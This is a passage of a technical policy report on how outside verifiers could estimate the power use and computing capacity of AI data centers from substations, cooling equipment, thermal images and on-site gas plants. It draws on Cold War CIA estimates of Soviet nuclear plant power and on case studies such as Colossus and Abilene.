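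Reeves still did not know the location of South Substation to within 20 miles, and "South" might have been a cover name for the substation at the Verkh Neyvinsk plant. In the mid-1950s the United States had let balloons with cameras drift across the Soviet Union, and it recovered some of them. One of their photographs showed the right-of-way of the lines from Kama much farther south than Reeves expected, so the substation had to be south of Sverdlovsk and could not be the one at Verkh Neyvinsk. The reported 85 miles of line between South and Kamensk also fitted the map. Reeves judged from the width of another right-of-way through the trees that it held two 110 kV lines.

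Reeves used a published line length to work out the route of two 220 kV lines. The technical press had reported that both ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching Sverdlovsk from the north. A book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles, which the censors had presumably thought harmless to publish. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk. He worked out that both lines went to the nuclear plant there and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

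Another balloon, recovered off Iceland, had photographed the same right-of-way bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two nuclear sites.

Reeves needed three months to understand the photograph and two more to work out its implications. He later counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thought the true totals might be higher, since Reeves probably remembered only the more important items.

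Reeves also had some luck. A second copy of the *Ogonyok* picture, cropped slightly higher, let him infer that Verkh Neyvinsk had a 220 kV substation. A Soviet journal had also reported a 1948 conference's plan for expanding the Urals power supply. He used this plan to interpret later construction, correctly assuming that most of the expansion was for nuclear plants.

### From lines and power stations to megawatts

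Reeves gave his estimates in April 1959. A U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed two of the three sites that July.

| Site | Estimated power | Supply Reeves identified | Result of the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent | Seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines | Estimate about 10 percent high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent | Mainly the Argayash power station, with backup from the grid | Cloud hid the site |
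| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | The local power station | Substations as he had deduced |

The substation boards in the photograph had rows of dots. If these were transformers, Reeves could have added them up to estimate the power passing through each large substation quite closely, whereas switches would only show how many circuits met there. He decided that the dots nearest the lines were switches, as the U-2 photographs later confirmed, so he worked from the lines and the power stations instead.

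Calculating power from a network starts from the rule that power entering a station must either leave it or be used there. Lowenhaupt does not give Reeves's arithmetic, but other sources allow a rough calculation. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), an American report based partly on aircraft and satellite photographs, puts the Nizhnyaya Tura power station at 550 MW. A second station, Verkhniy Tagil, stood close to Verkh Neyvinsk and mainly served the diffusion plant. Reeves could see from the diagram that it had five generators. The first was a 100 MW unit, according to *История становления и развития уральской энергосистемы в 1920–1950-е гг* (Липовцева, Михеев and colleagues, 2017), a Russian history of the Urals grid. If all five were that size, the two stations could generate 1,050 MW. Subtracting up to 100 MW for the site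 at Nizhnyaya Tura leaves at least 950 MW for Verkh Neyvinsk.

This sum ignores exchanges with the rest of the grid and the power stations' own consumption, so its close match to Reeves's figure is partly luck. Still, it suggests why he didn't need transformer ratings. He knew roughly how much the power stations produced and had ruled out most other customers. The lines alone would have been a worse guide. If each could carry 600 amperes, the thermal formula from the previous section gives the ten lines into Verkh Neyvinsk a capacity of nearly 1,500 MVA, about one and a half times his estimate.

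The U-2 result implies a true figure of about 910 MW, well within Reeves's margin. But that result was itself an American estimate from photographs, not a meter reading at the plant, and Lowenhaupt does not explain how the analysts made it. If they shared one of Reeves's assumptions, they could have made the same mistake. Lowenhaupt was also describing a friend's success, and one good result at one site does not establish how often such estimates are right.

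### A lead and a failed search

In one case in the 1961 report, analysts had the same kind of evidence but did not know what the lines supplied. Near the town of Arti, southwest of Sverdlovsk, analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center found the rights-of-way of two probable 110 kV lines running into an area hidden by cloud. One came from a substation at Mikhaylovskiy and the other from Nyazepetrovsk. The maps showed no industry that needed such a supply, although there were hints of a chemical plant. The analysts suggested that the power might have an undisclosed use and marked the area for further study.

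This was a reasonable lead, but a single line running from Mikhaylovskiy to Nyazepetrovsk through Arti, perhaps supplying the town on the way, would have looked the same where it was visible. None of the ten closed nuclear cities that Bukharin lists was at Arti. The lines could have supplied some other secret facility, but two lines entering a cloud are weak evidence of one.

The Urals had an estimated 6,500 MW of generating capacity, and the report says the analysts were told to look between Sverdlovsk and the town of Verkhniy Ufaley for new industry that could account for the large amount of power there. They found none, but cloud hid much of the area, so they could not rule out a large factory. There may also have been no such factory, because the grid could carry surplus power to customers elsewhere, including the known nuclear sites. Analysts therefore can't tell where unaccounted-for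 electricity went by subtraction alone.

Many of the substations the analysts found had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. More than a dozen served, or probably served, electrified railways. The analysts used a Soviet passenger timetable from the summer of 1957 to identify the railway lines.

### What Russian sources later disclosed

Publications since the Cold War have not replaced Reeves's figures with measured ones. Липовцева and colleagues repeat the CIA's estimates for 1959, so their book does not independently confirm them. They do quote a 1946 Soviet order to supply the Verkh Neyvinsk plant with 25 MW from May 1947 and 50 MW from that August. Another order forbade power companies to cut off customers doing secret nuclear work, even though the Urals was already short of electricity. Other factories ran short of power, and in the first half of 1947 the Urals aluminum plant lost 2,500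 tonnes of metal production as a result. Unexplained shortages like this might also have helped the CIA, if it had learned of them at the time.

*History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) allows an indirect check. It uses later Russian disclosures to estimate that the plant could produce 0.9 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. American diffusion plants of the period used very roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that efficiency, 1,000 MW supplied all year would produce about 2.9 million SWU, 1.6 to 3.2 times Podvig's figures.

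The most likely reason for the gap is that the Soviet equipment was much less efficient. Reeves and the U-2 analysts may also have both overestimated the power, or Podvig's capacities may be too low. Bukharin reports that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but was very unsure of their efficiency, and therefore of their output. Knowing the plant's power use to within 10 percent was not enough to determine how much uranium it was enriching.

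Power use then stopped being a reliable guide to output, because the Soviet Union replaced diffusion with centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it and need only a small fraction of the electricity. Soviet officials chose the new method in 1958, according to *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, an article from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. A pilot plant had already started in 1957 inside one of the old diffusion buildings at Verkh Neyvinsk. Podvig estimates that a full-scale centrifuge plant raised the site's capacity by about 40 percent between 1964 and 1966. By 1971 the whole site could produce about 6.2 million SWU a year, more than three times its capacity in 1962. Analysts watching only the power lines would have missed most of this growth. A 1964 American intelligence estimate judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the diffusion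 plants were so large.

### How far the comparison with data centers holds

Like a diffusion plant, an AI data center uses a great deal of power around the clock, and its power lines extend beyond any fence. For both, an analyst who has estimated the power supply must still convert it to output, which depends on equipment that nobody can see from outside. Newer chips can raise a data center's computing capacity without new power lines or substations, much as centrifuges raised Soviet enrichment.

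But Reeves measured the power supply of sites that the CIA already knew of or suspected, and did not discover them from the grid. The CIA found the nuclear complex at Tomsk, in Siberia, by other means, as Lowenhaupt describes in his other article. A German prisoner of war who had worked nearby as a tailor reported that 12,000 prisoners had gone to work in a fenced area. A fur hat from a former Tomsk resident carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. A U-2 then photographed the place the tailor had described. A data center doesn't leave a telltale material on people's clothes, so a verifier would have fewer ways to confirm a suspicion.

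Tomsk would also have been a difficult case for Reeves's method. The site had its own 400 MW power plant as well as connections to the grid. Its diffusion plant was about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, so at the same efficiency it would have needed about 330 MW. The power plant could have supplied all of that, and an estimate based only on incoming lines might have missed that demand.

The Urals plants were unusually large for their grid. Липовцева and colleagues calculate that the three sites could use about 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 27 percent of the electricity the region produced in 1956. A 5 percent error in the other 27.5 billion would have changed the remainder attributed to the plants by about 160 MW on average. In a region that uses 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about average for a Chinese province today, the same percentage error would be 1,700 MW. That is more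 than New Carlisle's total demand, so subtraction is unlikely to reveal a single data center in such a region.

Tracing power along lines should still work on a modern grid, but it is harder where many lines and power stations serve the same area. Reeves benefited from a sparse network in which one large power station supplied almost nobody except the nuclear sites. His estimates were also less precise for smaller sites, with a margin of 15 percent at 1,000 MW, 30 percent at 150 MW, and only an upper limit of 100 MW for the smallest site. Many data centers that an agreement would cover are closer in size to the two smaller sites, and nobody tested his power estimates for those.

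Today's verifier has a large advantage over Reeves, who had to guess whether dots on a wall were switches or transformers. If the equipment stands outdoors, the verifier can tell the two apart in a sharp satellite image and count the transformers to supplement the evidence Reeves relied on, which came from lines and power stations.

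## How substation capacity compares with demand at known data centers

Substation capacity roughly indicates the most power a finished data center can draw from the grid, but not how much it is drawing on a given day. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, capacity and demand were within a few percent of each other in November 2026. Eight months earlier, with the same substations already operating, capacity was about four times demand. In Virginia, the world's largest data center market, peak demand is slightly under half the capacity data center owners have contracted for.

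Properly testing a substation estimate requires the transformer ratings, the contracted load and a meter reading from the same site. Utilities rarely publish all three, so most of the comparisons below are between two estimates.

### The third substation at Colossus

Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, has three substations. In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), annotated a satellite image to show the existing substation to the northeast and a planned 150 MW one to the northwest. The third later appeared to the southeast. An analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW, since it was roughly the same size as the northwestern one.

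The utility MLGW (2025) reported in May that xAI was receiving 150 MW, including 142 MW through the new northwestern substation. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a second new substation was under construction to supply it.

This is one site, and the analyst had an unusually good reference in the substation next door. The same customer had paid for both substations to meet two equal requests to the same utility, so they were likely to have similar equipment. Without that reference, an analyst would have had to guess the transformer ratings. The test also wasn't blind, because MLGW had published the request five months before the date of the image. The 150 MW figure is the supply that xAI requested, and the transformers may be able to carry much more, so the match doesn't establish that the analyst estimated the substation's capacity correctly.

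Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, also concluded from satellite images that the site has 300 MW of grid power. But it started from the same MLGW document, so its conclusion adds little independent confirmation.

Colossus's draw from the existing substation nearby would have been much easier to misjudge. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that MLGW would raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW for $760,000. An earlier MLGW notice says xAI had asked for another 100 MW, for a total of 150 MW, so the first 50 MW was probably meant to come through this substation. By May 2025 xAI was taking only 8 MW from it, so assigning the full 50 MW to Colossus would have overstated its draw from the substation by a factor of about six.

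Estimates of the whole site's demand based on its grid infrastructure have mostly been too low. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 278 MW in February 2025. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, total demand would be 330 to 390 MW. A satellite image from March 6 showed that the northwestern substation was still not quite connected, so the grid could have supplied about 50 MW at most. Gas turbines at the site must have supplied most of the rest.

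By June 2026 the estimated IT power was 340 MW, which would bring the site's total demand to about 410 to 480 MW, compared with 300 MW available from the grid. This gap is less certain because Anthropic, which rents the site, gave the site's capacity as more than 300 MW, and Epoch AI presumes that this figure is IT power. If it is total power, the grid could supply nearly all of the demand.

### Six estimates for Abilene

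The Abilene campus has eight buildings and two substations. *Abilene Data Center Development*, a page by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations, lists the first at 200 MW with a 138 kV connection and the second at 1 GW with a 345 kV connection. Together they can supply 1.2 GW, or 150 MW per building.

Epoch AI has six sources for each building's total power, with figures from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from its models of cooling equipment and chips. After comparing them, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The substation figure is only 2 percent higher, but the two numbers aren't independent because Epoch AI's evidence included the substations.

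Oracle, which owns the chips, provided a better check in September 2026, when it said it had delivered six buildings with a combined 618 MW to its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats this as IT power, or 103 MW per building. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, each building would need 124 to 144 MW in total, a little less than either of the other figures.

This comparison relies on the contractor's published capacities. An analyst with only a satellite image would have counted five main transformers at the larger substation and had to guess their ratings, which Mortenson doesn't give. If the analyst assumed 200 to 300 MVA each and allowed for the loss of one, the firm capacity would be 800 to 1,200 MVA. Adding the older substation's 200 MW, and treating MVA as MW, gives 125 to 175 MW per building. The likely answer is inside that range, which is about as wide as the spread of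 Epoch AI's six figures.

Counting the transformers could also have misled an analyst, because three of the five were temporary units, used because equipment was so scarce. Mortenson expected to finish replacing them by October 2026. An analyst who identified the temporary model would not necessarily have known the rating of its replacement.

A much larger mismatch arose because the substation was ready before most of the buildings. Mortenson had the larger substation fully energized by March 10, 2026, when Epoch AI judged that only two buildings were operating. At 147 MW each, they could draw 294 MW, about a quarter of the grid capacity. The share rose to half in late May, three quarters in September and 98 percent in November, when Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were running.

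Even experienced analysts can confuse a data center's IT power with the total power it needs. Epoch AI wrote that the 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, although by its own figure they would need 294 MW. It may have compared the substation's capacity with the buildings' IT power, which is 206 MW. The shortage may never have mattered, because Mortenson energized the first transformer at the larger substation on December 19, 2025, five days before Epoch AI's date for the second building.

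### The known sites compared

The table compares these cases with the Loudoun County substation that Dominion Energy planned in Virginia, which is the clearest example in a public filing of total transformer capacity listed alongside projected load. When the ratio of capacity to demand is above 1, an analyst who inferred demand from the grid equipment would overestimate it.

| Site and date | Grid capacity | Demand | Capacity ÷ demand | Basis of the demand figure |
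|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, existing substation, May 2025 | 50 MW (planned) | 8 MW | 6.3 | Supply reported by MLGW |
| Colossus, northwestern substation, May 2025 | 150 MW | 142 MW | 1.1 | Supply reported by MLGW |
| Colossus, whole site, February 2025 | 50 MW (planned) | 330–390 MW | 0.1–0.2 | Epoch AI's IT power times peak PUE |
| Colossus, whole site, June 2026 | 300 MW | 410–480 MW | 0.6–0.7 | Epoch AI's IT power times peak PUE |
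| Abilene, March 2026 | 1,200 MW | 294 MW | 4.1 | Two buildings at 147 MW |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 1,200 MW | 1,176 MW | 1.0 | Eight buildings at 147 MW |
| Loudoun County substation, as planned | 476 MVA | 246 MVA | 1.9 | Dominion Energy's projection |

None of the demand figures is a published meter reading of a site's peak demand. The two from MLGW come closest, but they add up to exactly the 150 MW that xAI had requested, so they are probably the supply made available rather than the highest load recorded.

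Contractors' pages can add sites to such a table but seldom include every figure needed to complete a row. HDR's *Microsoft Data Center Interconnection*, for example, describes a new substation and a 360 MW connection for a campus in Chelan County, Washington, but does not give the campus's actual demand.

### Why the two figures differ

Redundancy is the most predictable reason that substation capacity exceeds demand. An analyst can correct for it after working out whether the owner duplicates the whole supply or follows N-1, which requires only enough spare capacity to carry the load if one component fails.

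Capacity built for later phases is harder to correct for, because a finished substation looks the same whether the next building will open in a month or never. In January 2026, the larger substation at Abilene was nearly complete, but most of the last four buildings had few or no chillers.

Data centers take time to fill after power becomes available. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that Dominion Energy's cloud customers in Virginia usually take three to five years to grow into their capacity. Colocation providers, which rent data center space to other firms, take five to seven years, and cryptocurrency miners take about one. Abilene filled up in under eight months, so large AI sites may behave more like the miners.

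A substation can also look finished before it is connected to the data center. The third one at Colossus looked complete in September 2025, but Epoch AI saw no connection to the building, and construction in the yard was still under way a month later. The connecting cables were visible in an image from February 2026. An analyst should therefore look for the link between the substation and the data hall before counting the substation's capacity.

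Sharing explains some of the largest overestimates at single substations, as with the old one at Colossus. On-site generation causes underestimates. At Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers in August 2025, with roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity. The image showed no substation on the site, so an estimate based on substations alone would have put its demand at zero.

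A campus may use only part of its capacity because a landlord has empty halls or because servers often draw less than their rated power. Some of its electricity may also go to ordinary computing. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio in April 2026, after an industry expert said they were not the ones Meta had retrofitted. An observer can't tell from the grid works whether the computers behind a substation are AI chips or something else.

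### Contracted capacity and metered demand

Utilities know how much power their customers use, and some publish combined totals for their data centers. Dominion Energy's figures are the most useful because, according to Blackwell (2026), its customers must sign an electric service agreement for the installed capacity after the grid works are finished and before the power comes on. Comparing the capacity in those agreements with demand is therefore close to comparing the capacity of the grid works with demand.

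In 2024 the agreements covered 8,115 MW, and the customers' billed peak demand was 3,584 MW, 44 percent of that. In 2025 the combined peak was about 4 GW. Agreements signed by July of that year totaled 9.8 GW, but Blackwell's chart puts only 8,885 MW of this in 2025 and the rest in later years. The peak was 45 percent of the 2025 amount and 41 percent of the full 9.8 GW.

These data centers drew an average of about 40 percent of their contracted capacity in 2024. Blackwell puts their load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, at about 90 percent, so demand is nearly constant and daily swings don't explain the gap. Epoch AI's figure of 60 to 80 percent, given earlier, is higher, probably because it is a share of the data center's own capacity, whereas a contract with the utility can cover halls that are still empty.

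Blackwell attributes much of the difference to colocation companies, which sell capacity and compete for the same tenants. Several may reserve power for business that only one of them will win. A government building a secret data center for its own use would have less reason to leave capacity idle, so the Virginia percentage is probably too low for such a site once it is finished.

Demand may be even lower than these percentages when measured against all the transformers visible in a photograph. If the contracted capacity is what a substation can deliver after losing one of four equal transformers, a demand of 44 percent of that capacity is only 33 percent of what all four can deliver.

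The figures for Texas are similar. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. Its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) reports that the load of data centers due to enter service from 2022 to 2024 was 49.8 percent of what they had requested.

ERCOT applies a second reduction to projects backed only by a letter from a utility officer, without a signed contract. Of the load in such letters due in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. For a 100 MW data center of this kind, ERCOT therefore plans for

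100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

A verifier who knows only about the request could start from a figure like this, but one who can see a working substation should leave out the 55.4 percent, because it mainly accounts for projects that are late or never happen.

More recent numbers cover all large loads in Texas, including cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT (2026) counted 5.9 GW in operation in April 2026 and another 3.2 GW that had approval to draw power but were not operating. About a third of the approved load was therefore not in use. The 5.9 GW figure overstates demand at any one time because ERCOT adds up each customer's highest demand, even if those peaks came at different times (ERCOT, *February TAC Report*, 2026).

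Earlier stages of the process are much weaker evidence. ERCOT had applications for 445.8 GW of large loads by 2033, and the applicants had not submitted any studies for 321 GW of that. In May 2026, ERCOT asked the state regulator to let it adjust its long-term forecast. One option was to base the adjustment on the share of expected computing loads that had switched on, according to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

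In Virginia, Dominion Energy had 47 GW under some form of contract in July 2025, but 30.1 GW of that was only for engineering studies, which a customer can order with a $250,000 deposit and then abandon. The company forecasts 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046. An analyst who finds a contract for a large load should check whether it pays for a study, for construction or for electricity.

### Counting cooling equipment instead

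Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Much of this equipment is outdoors or on the roof, so analysts can use it to estimate a site's power use without any information about the grid connection.

Epoch AI's model starts with the type of cooling. A chiller uses a refrigeration cycle to cool the water or other liquid that carries heat out of the data hall, and an air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils to get rid of the heat. A cooling tower evaporates water instead, usually under a few very large fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to relate cooling capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit. An analyst identifies the equipment, counts it, and calculates

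IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the first step. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI's estimate was also nearly perfect in the other case where it knew the true cooling capacity.

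Elsewhere, Epoch AI had to compare the model with reference values such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of those values. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. The model could perform worse on new sites. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be from half to twice the modeled figure, depending on how the operator runs it.

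Epoch AI gives its estimates of data center IT power an overall margin of a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, so the true figure for a 100 MW estimate would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. This is the closest thing to a published error range for estimating data center power from outside. It covers known sites, and many of the estimates also draw on permits and company statements, so an analyst with only a photograph should expect larger errors.

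Misidentifying the type of cooling can make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it used the model for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they don't evaporate water. The method doesn't work at all for some designs, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

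Cooling equipment shows how much of a campus is ready more clearly than a substation does, because owners install it building by building, while one substation may serve every building they plan. In January 2026, Abilene's third building visibly had all its chillers and the fourth had about 80 percent of its own, but the substation did not show each building's progress. Cooling equipment also reveals sites like Colossus 2 that run on their own power plants.

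The substation remains a useful check because it does not depend on recognizing the type of cooling. If Fairwater's substation had been able to supply only 500 MW, for instance, an estimate of 1.5 GW would have needed an explanation, such as a large power plant on the site. If the two methods agree, the analyst can be more confident in both. If cooling capacity is much lower than grid capacity, the likely reasons are unfinished phases or redundancy. If it is much higher, the analyst should look for on-site generation or a misidentified fan.

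### What thermal images add

Transformers and chillers look the same in an ordinary photograph whether they are on or off. Epoch AI had counted Abilene's third and fourth buildings as operating from April 1, 2026, partly because they looked complete. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity had therefore been twice the real figure for three weeks, and it moved its date for the other two buildings to late May.

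A thermal camera might have detected this, because it measures infrared radiation from warm surfaces. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center starts operating, but a verifier looking for a secret site would usually need a satellite. SatVu, a British company, launched a thermal satellite called HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to show useful detail on buildings and infrastructure, but it lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research, so nobody yet knows how reliable the method would be.

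The cooling equipment is the best place to look for heat. A building that draws 150 MW releases almost 150 MW of heat, most of it through a few rows of chillers or towers. A large transformer wastes well under 1 percent of the power passing through it, so one carrying 200 MW might give off less than 1 MW. Its tank, about 8 meters long, would also be only two or three pixels across in a HotSat-2 image.

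Heat from transformers can still help indicate whether a substation is in use and how heavily. An energized transformer gives off a little heat from its core even when it supplies no load. Its windings add more heat as the load grows, though at half load they produce only a quarter of their full-load heat. Warm transformers therefore suggest that the substation is live, and transformers that stay hot through many nights are probably carrying a substantial load.

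Converting temperature into megawatts is much harder, because wind, sunlight and fan speed all affect how warm a surface gets. Cooling towers carry away most of their heat in water vapor, so they can look cooler than chillers removing the same amount of heat. A single image covers only a moment, and an operator may have paused the computers for maintenance. Repeated images taken at night could show that a building started running and kept running, which substation capacity cannot show.

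### How wide the error range should be

The public data do not support a statistical error range for substation estimates, because they cover too few sites and analysts chose those sites for being unusually well documented. Most of the capacity figures came from utilities and contractors, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how well someone can estimate capacity from an image. The demand figures are mostly estimates.

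If a site has one customer, operating buildings and a known firm capacity, its peak draw from the grid is probably between a quarter of that capacity and all of it, which a verifier could use as a rough working range. Abilene matches the lower end in March 2026 and the upper end in November. The figures from Virginia and Texas suggest a middle value of about half, although a finished AI site may well be closer to full capacity.

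For the earlier example with a ceiling of 454 MW, this gives a range of about 110 to 450 MW. But that ceiling depends on the analyst having the voltage, wires and transformer ratings right, and on the owner wanting uninterrupted power. Changing one of these assumptions at a time moved the ceiling to between 272 and 760 MW. Applying the same fractions to those limits gives about 70 to 760 MW, from which the verifier can conclude little more than that the site is a large load. Documents that give the transformer ratings, or a count of the cooling equipment, would narrow the range more than another photograph of the yard.

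The upper end matters most if an agreement limits computing capacity, because the owner can fill an empty hall after the image was taken.

A utility could help replace this judgment with a measured error rate. Dominion Energy has detailed meter data on its data center customers going back to 2013. It could give analysts unlabeled images of substations, ask them to estimate capacity and peak demand, and score the answers against its records without publishing any customer's data. Even 30 sites would help. If the estimates for 24 of them were within a factor of two, the method's true success rate on similar sites would probably be between 61 and 92 percent.

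## How a large load can leave little to see

A data center can draw tens of megawatts without new grid construction that an observer would recognize. The owner may generate the power on site, use a factory's existing connection, or put the substation in a building and the cables underground. The owner can also build in plain view and give a false explanation for the construction. Companies do most of these things for ordinary reasons, so these measures are rarely suspicious in themselves. They weaken the evidence most for loads of about 10 to 50 MW. At several hundred megawatts, an owner who avoids one kind of visible equipment usually has to install another.

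### Sites with their own power plants

A site that generates all its own power needs no grid connection, so a search along the high-voltage network can miss it. Such sites were rare among data centers until 2025. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants for American data centers, with a planned capacity of over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Construction has not begun on most of these plants; 4.9 GW is operating and 15.8 GW is under construction. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives a higher American total of 165 GW, from the research company BloombergNEF, and states that this is not a forecast of what developers will build.

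The operating capacity is growing fast. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Thomas, who runs the project-tracking company Cleanview, reports that it was only about 2 GW in June 2026, at four sites. Three quarters of that was at xAI's two campuses near Memphis, where the turbines totaled 1,498 MW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines there.

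On-site generation can remove all visible evidence of a grid connection, but the power plant itself is visible. Gas turbines stand in rows facing the same way, with cylindrical exhaust stacks and square air filters. Piston engines are harder to identify. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that about 46 percent of off-grid data centers plan to use simple turbines and about 34 percent piston engines. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 small generators of 450 kilowatts each, or 366 MW in total. An analyst could mistake rows of small generators for the diesel backup units that most data centers have, and waste time looking for a substation that doesn't exist.

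Turbines are a better guide to capacity than transformers, because manufacturers publish a rating for each model. The ten turbines at Abilene, which the site's developer finished in January 2026, can generate 360 MW, or 36 MW each. But the analyst has to identify the model, because those that Thomas describes at existing and planned data centers range from 16.5 to almost 220 MW each. Even if ten unidentified turbines were all smaller models, of up to about 50 MW, they could total anywhere from 165 to 500 MW. Adding the turbines to the grid supply can also overstate what a site needs. Abilene's turbines and substations together can provide 1,560 MW, about a third more than the eight buildings need, because the turbines can become backup once the grid supply is reliable.

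Colossus shows how quickly the number of turbines can change. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines. An aerial photograph from March 31, 2025, taken on a flight commissioned for the purpose, showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. The Federation of American Scientists could see 12 in a satellite image from October 19. A verifier relying on the permits in spring would have missed 20 turbines, and the October image alone would not have revealed that they had been there. GE Vernova, a turbine manufacturer, says it can install a 35 MW trailer-mounted unit in 14 days, so several could arrive between two images taken a month apart.

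Turbines also need a lot of fuel. A simple gas turbine turns roughly 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 100 MW takes about 286 MW of gas, or some 670,000 cubic meters a day. Delivering that much as liquefied gas would take around 25 tanker trucks a day, so a site of this size almost certainly needs a pipeline. At 10 MW, two or three trucks a day would be enough, and they would not stand out at an industrial site. The 186 MW that doesn't become electricity leaves the turbines as heat, in addition to the 100 MW of heat from the data center. An off-grid site should therefore be easier to find in a thermal image than a grid-powered site with the same demand.

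A buried pipeline leaves a cleared strip much like a power line's right-of-way, but without towers. The pipeline may also need public approval. New Mexico blocked the one for a planned 2.45 GW plant at Project Jupiter, one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening date.

Air permits can reveal a power plant before construction starts. *Scoop* (Thomas, 2026) describes a permit for 35 turbines with a capacity of up to 7.65 GW at GW Ranch in West Texas. The state granted it in January 2026, about seven months before Amazon confirmed that it had bought the site. But a 2025 Ohio law lets on-site plants win approval in 45 days without a public notice or hearing, and a government building a secret site could exempt itself from permitting. The verifier would then have to rely on physical evidence, which can be enough. In Utah, a plant for the data center company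 Novva started running with almost no press coverage, but a satellite image in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) shows four finished blocks of engines.

The cost of generating power on site probably wouldn't deter a government. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but developers accept this because they get it sooner. One developer ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion. Epoch AI puts the total capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the turbines would add only around 3 percent, before fuel and installation. Scarcity is a bigger obstacle, since buyers of the largest and most efficient turbines may have to wait until the early 2030s.

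Reliability is another drawback of these projects. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) lists it alongside local opposition. The power draw of AI training can change faster than a turbine can adjust its output, so owners add large batteries. Colossus had 324 MW of batteries by May 2025. Rows of white battery containers beside gas turbines are therefore a useful clue that the plant serves an AI data center.

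### Whether off-grid sites join the grid later

Epoch AI expects almost all sites with their own power to connect to the grid eventually, and most known plans support this. Amazon says it designed GW Ranch to switch to grid power when a connection becomes available. Meta's generators at El Paso will run off-grid for the first five years, after which the local utility will probably ask to connect them. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta's off-grid plant is a few hundred feet from a large utility substation, and Meta has told local officials it will pay for substations and transmission lines.

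The Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah are exceptions. Their developers plan to generate all the power on site, with no utility connection, and have ordered 2 GW of engines for Monarch and 4 GW for Joule. Neither campus was operating in June 2026, so it is too early to say whether a site of that size can run this way for years.

Even if Epoch AI is right, the connection may come too late to help a verifier. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. A site that spent its first five years off the grid, as El Paso will, could complete two such runs before a utility built anything for it. A government that wanted to keep the site secret might never connect it. A missing substation is therefore weak evidence that a large building is not a data center, especially if a gas pipeline runs nearby.

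### Spare capacity at existing industrial sites

A smelter, steel mill or refinery may already have a grid connection big enough for a data center, which would then need no new grid construction. Companies reuse old industrial sites for this reason. The Stargate site at Lordstown will probably use a factory's substation, and xAI put turbines at an old power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

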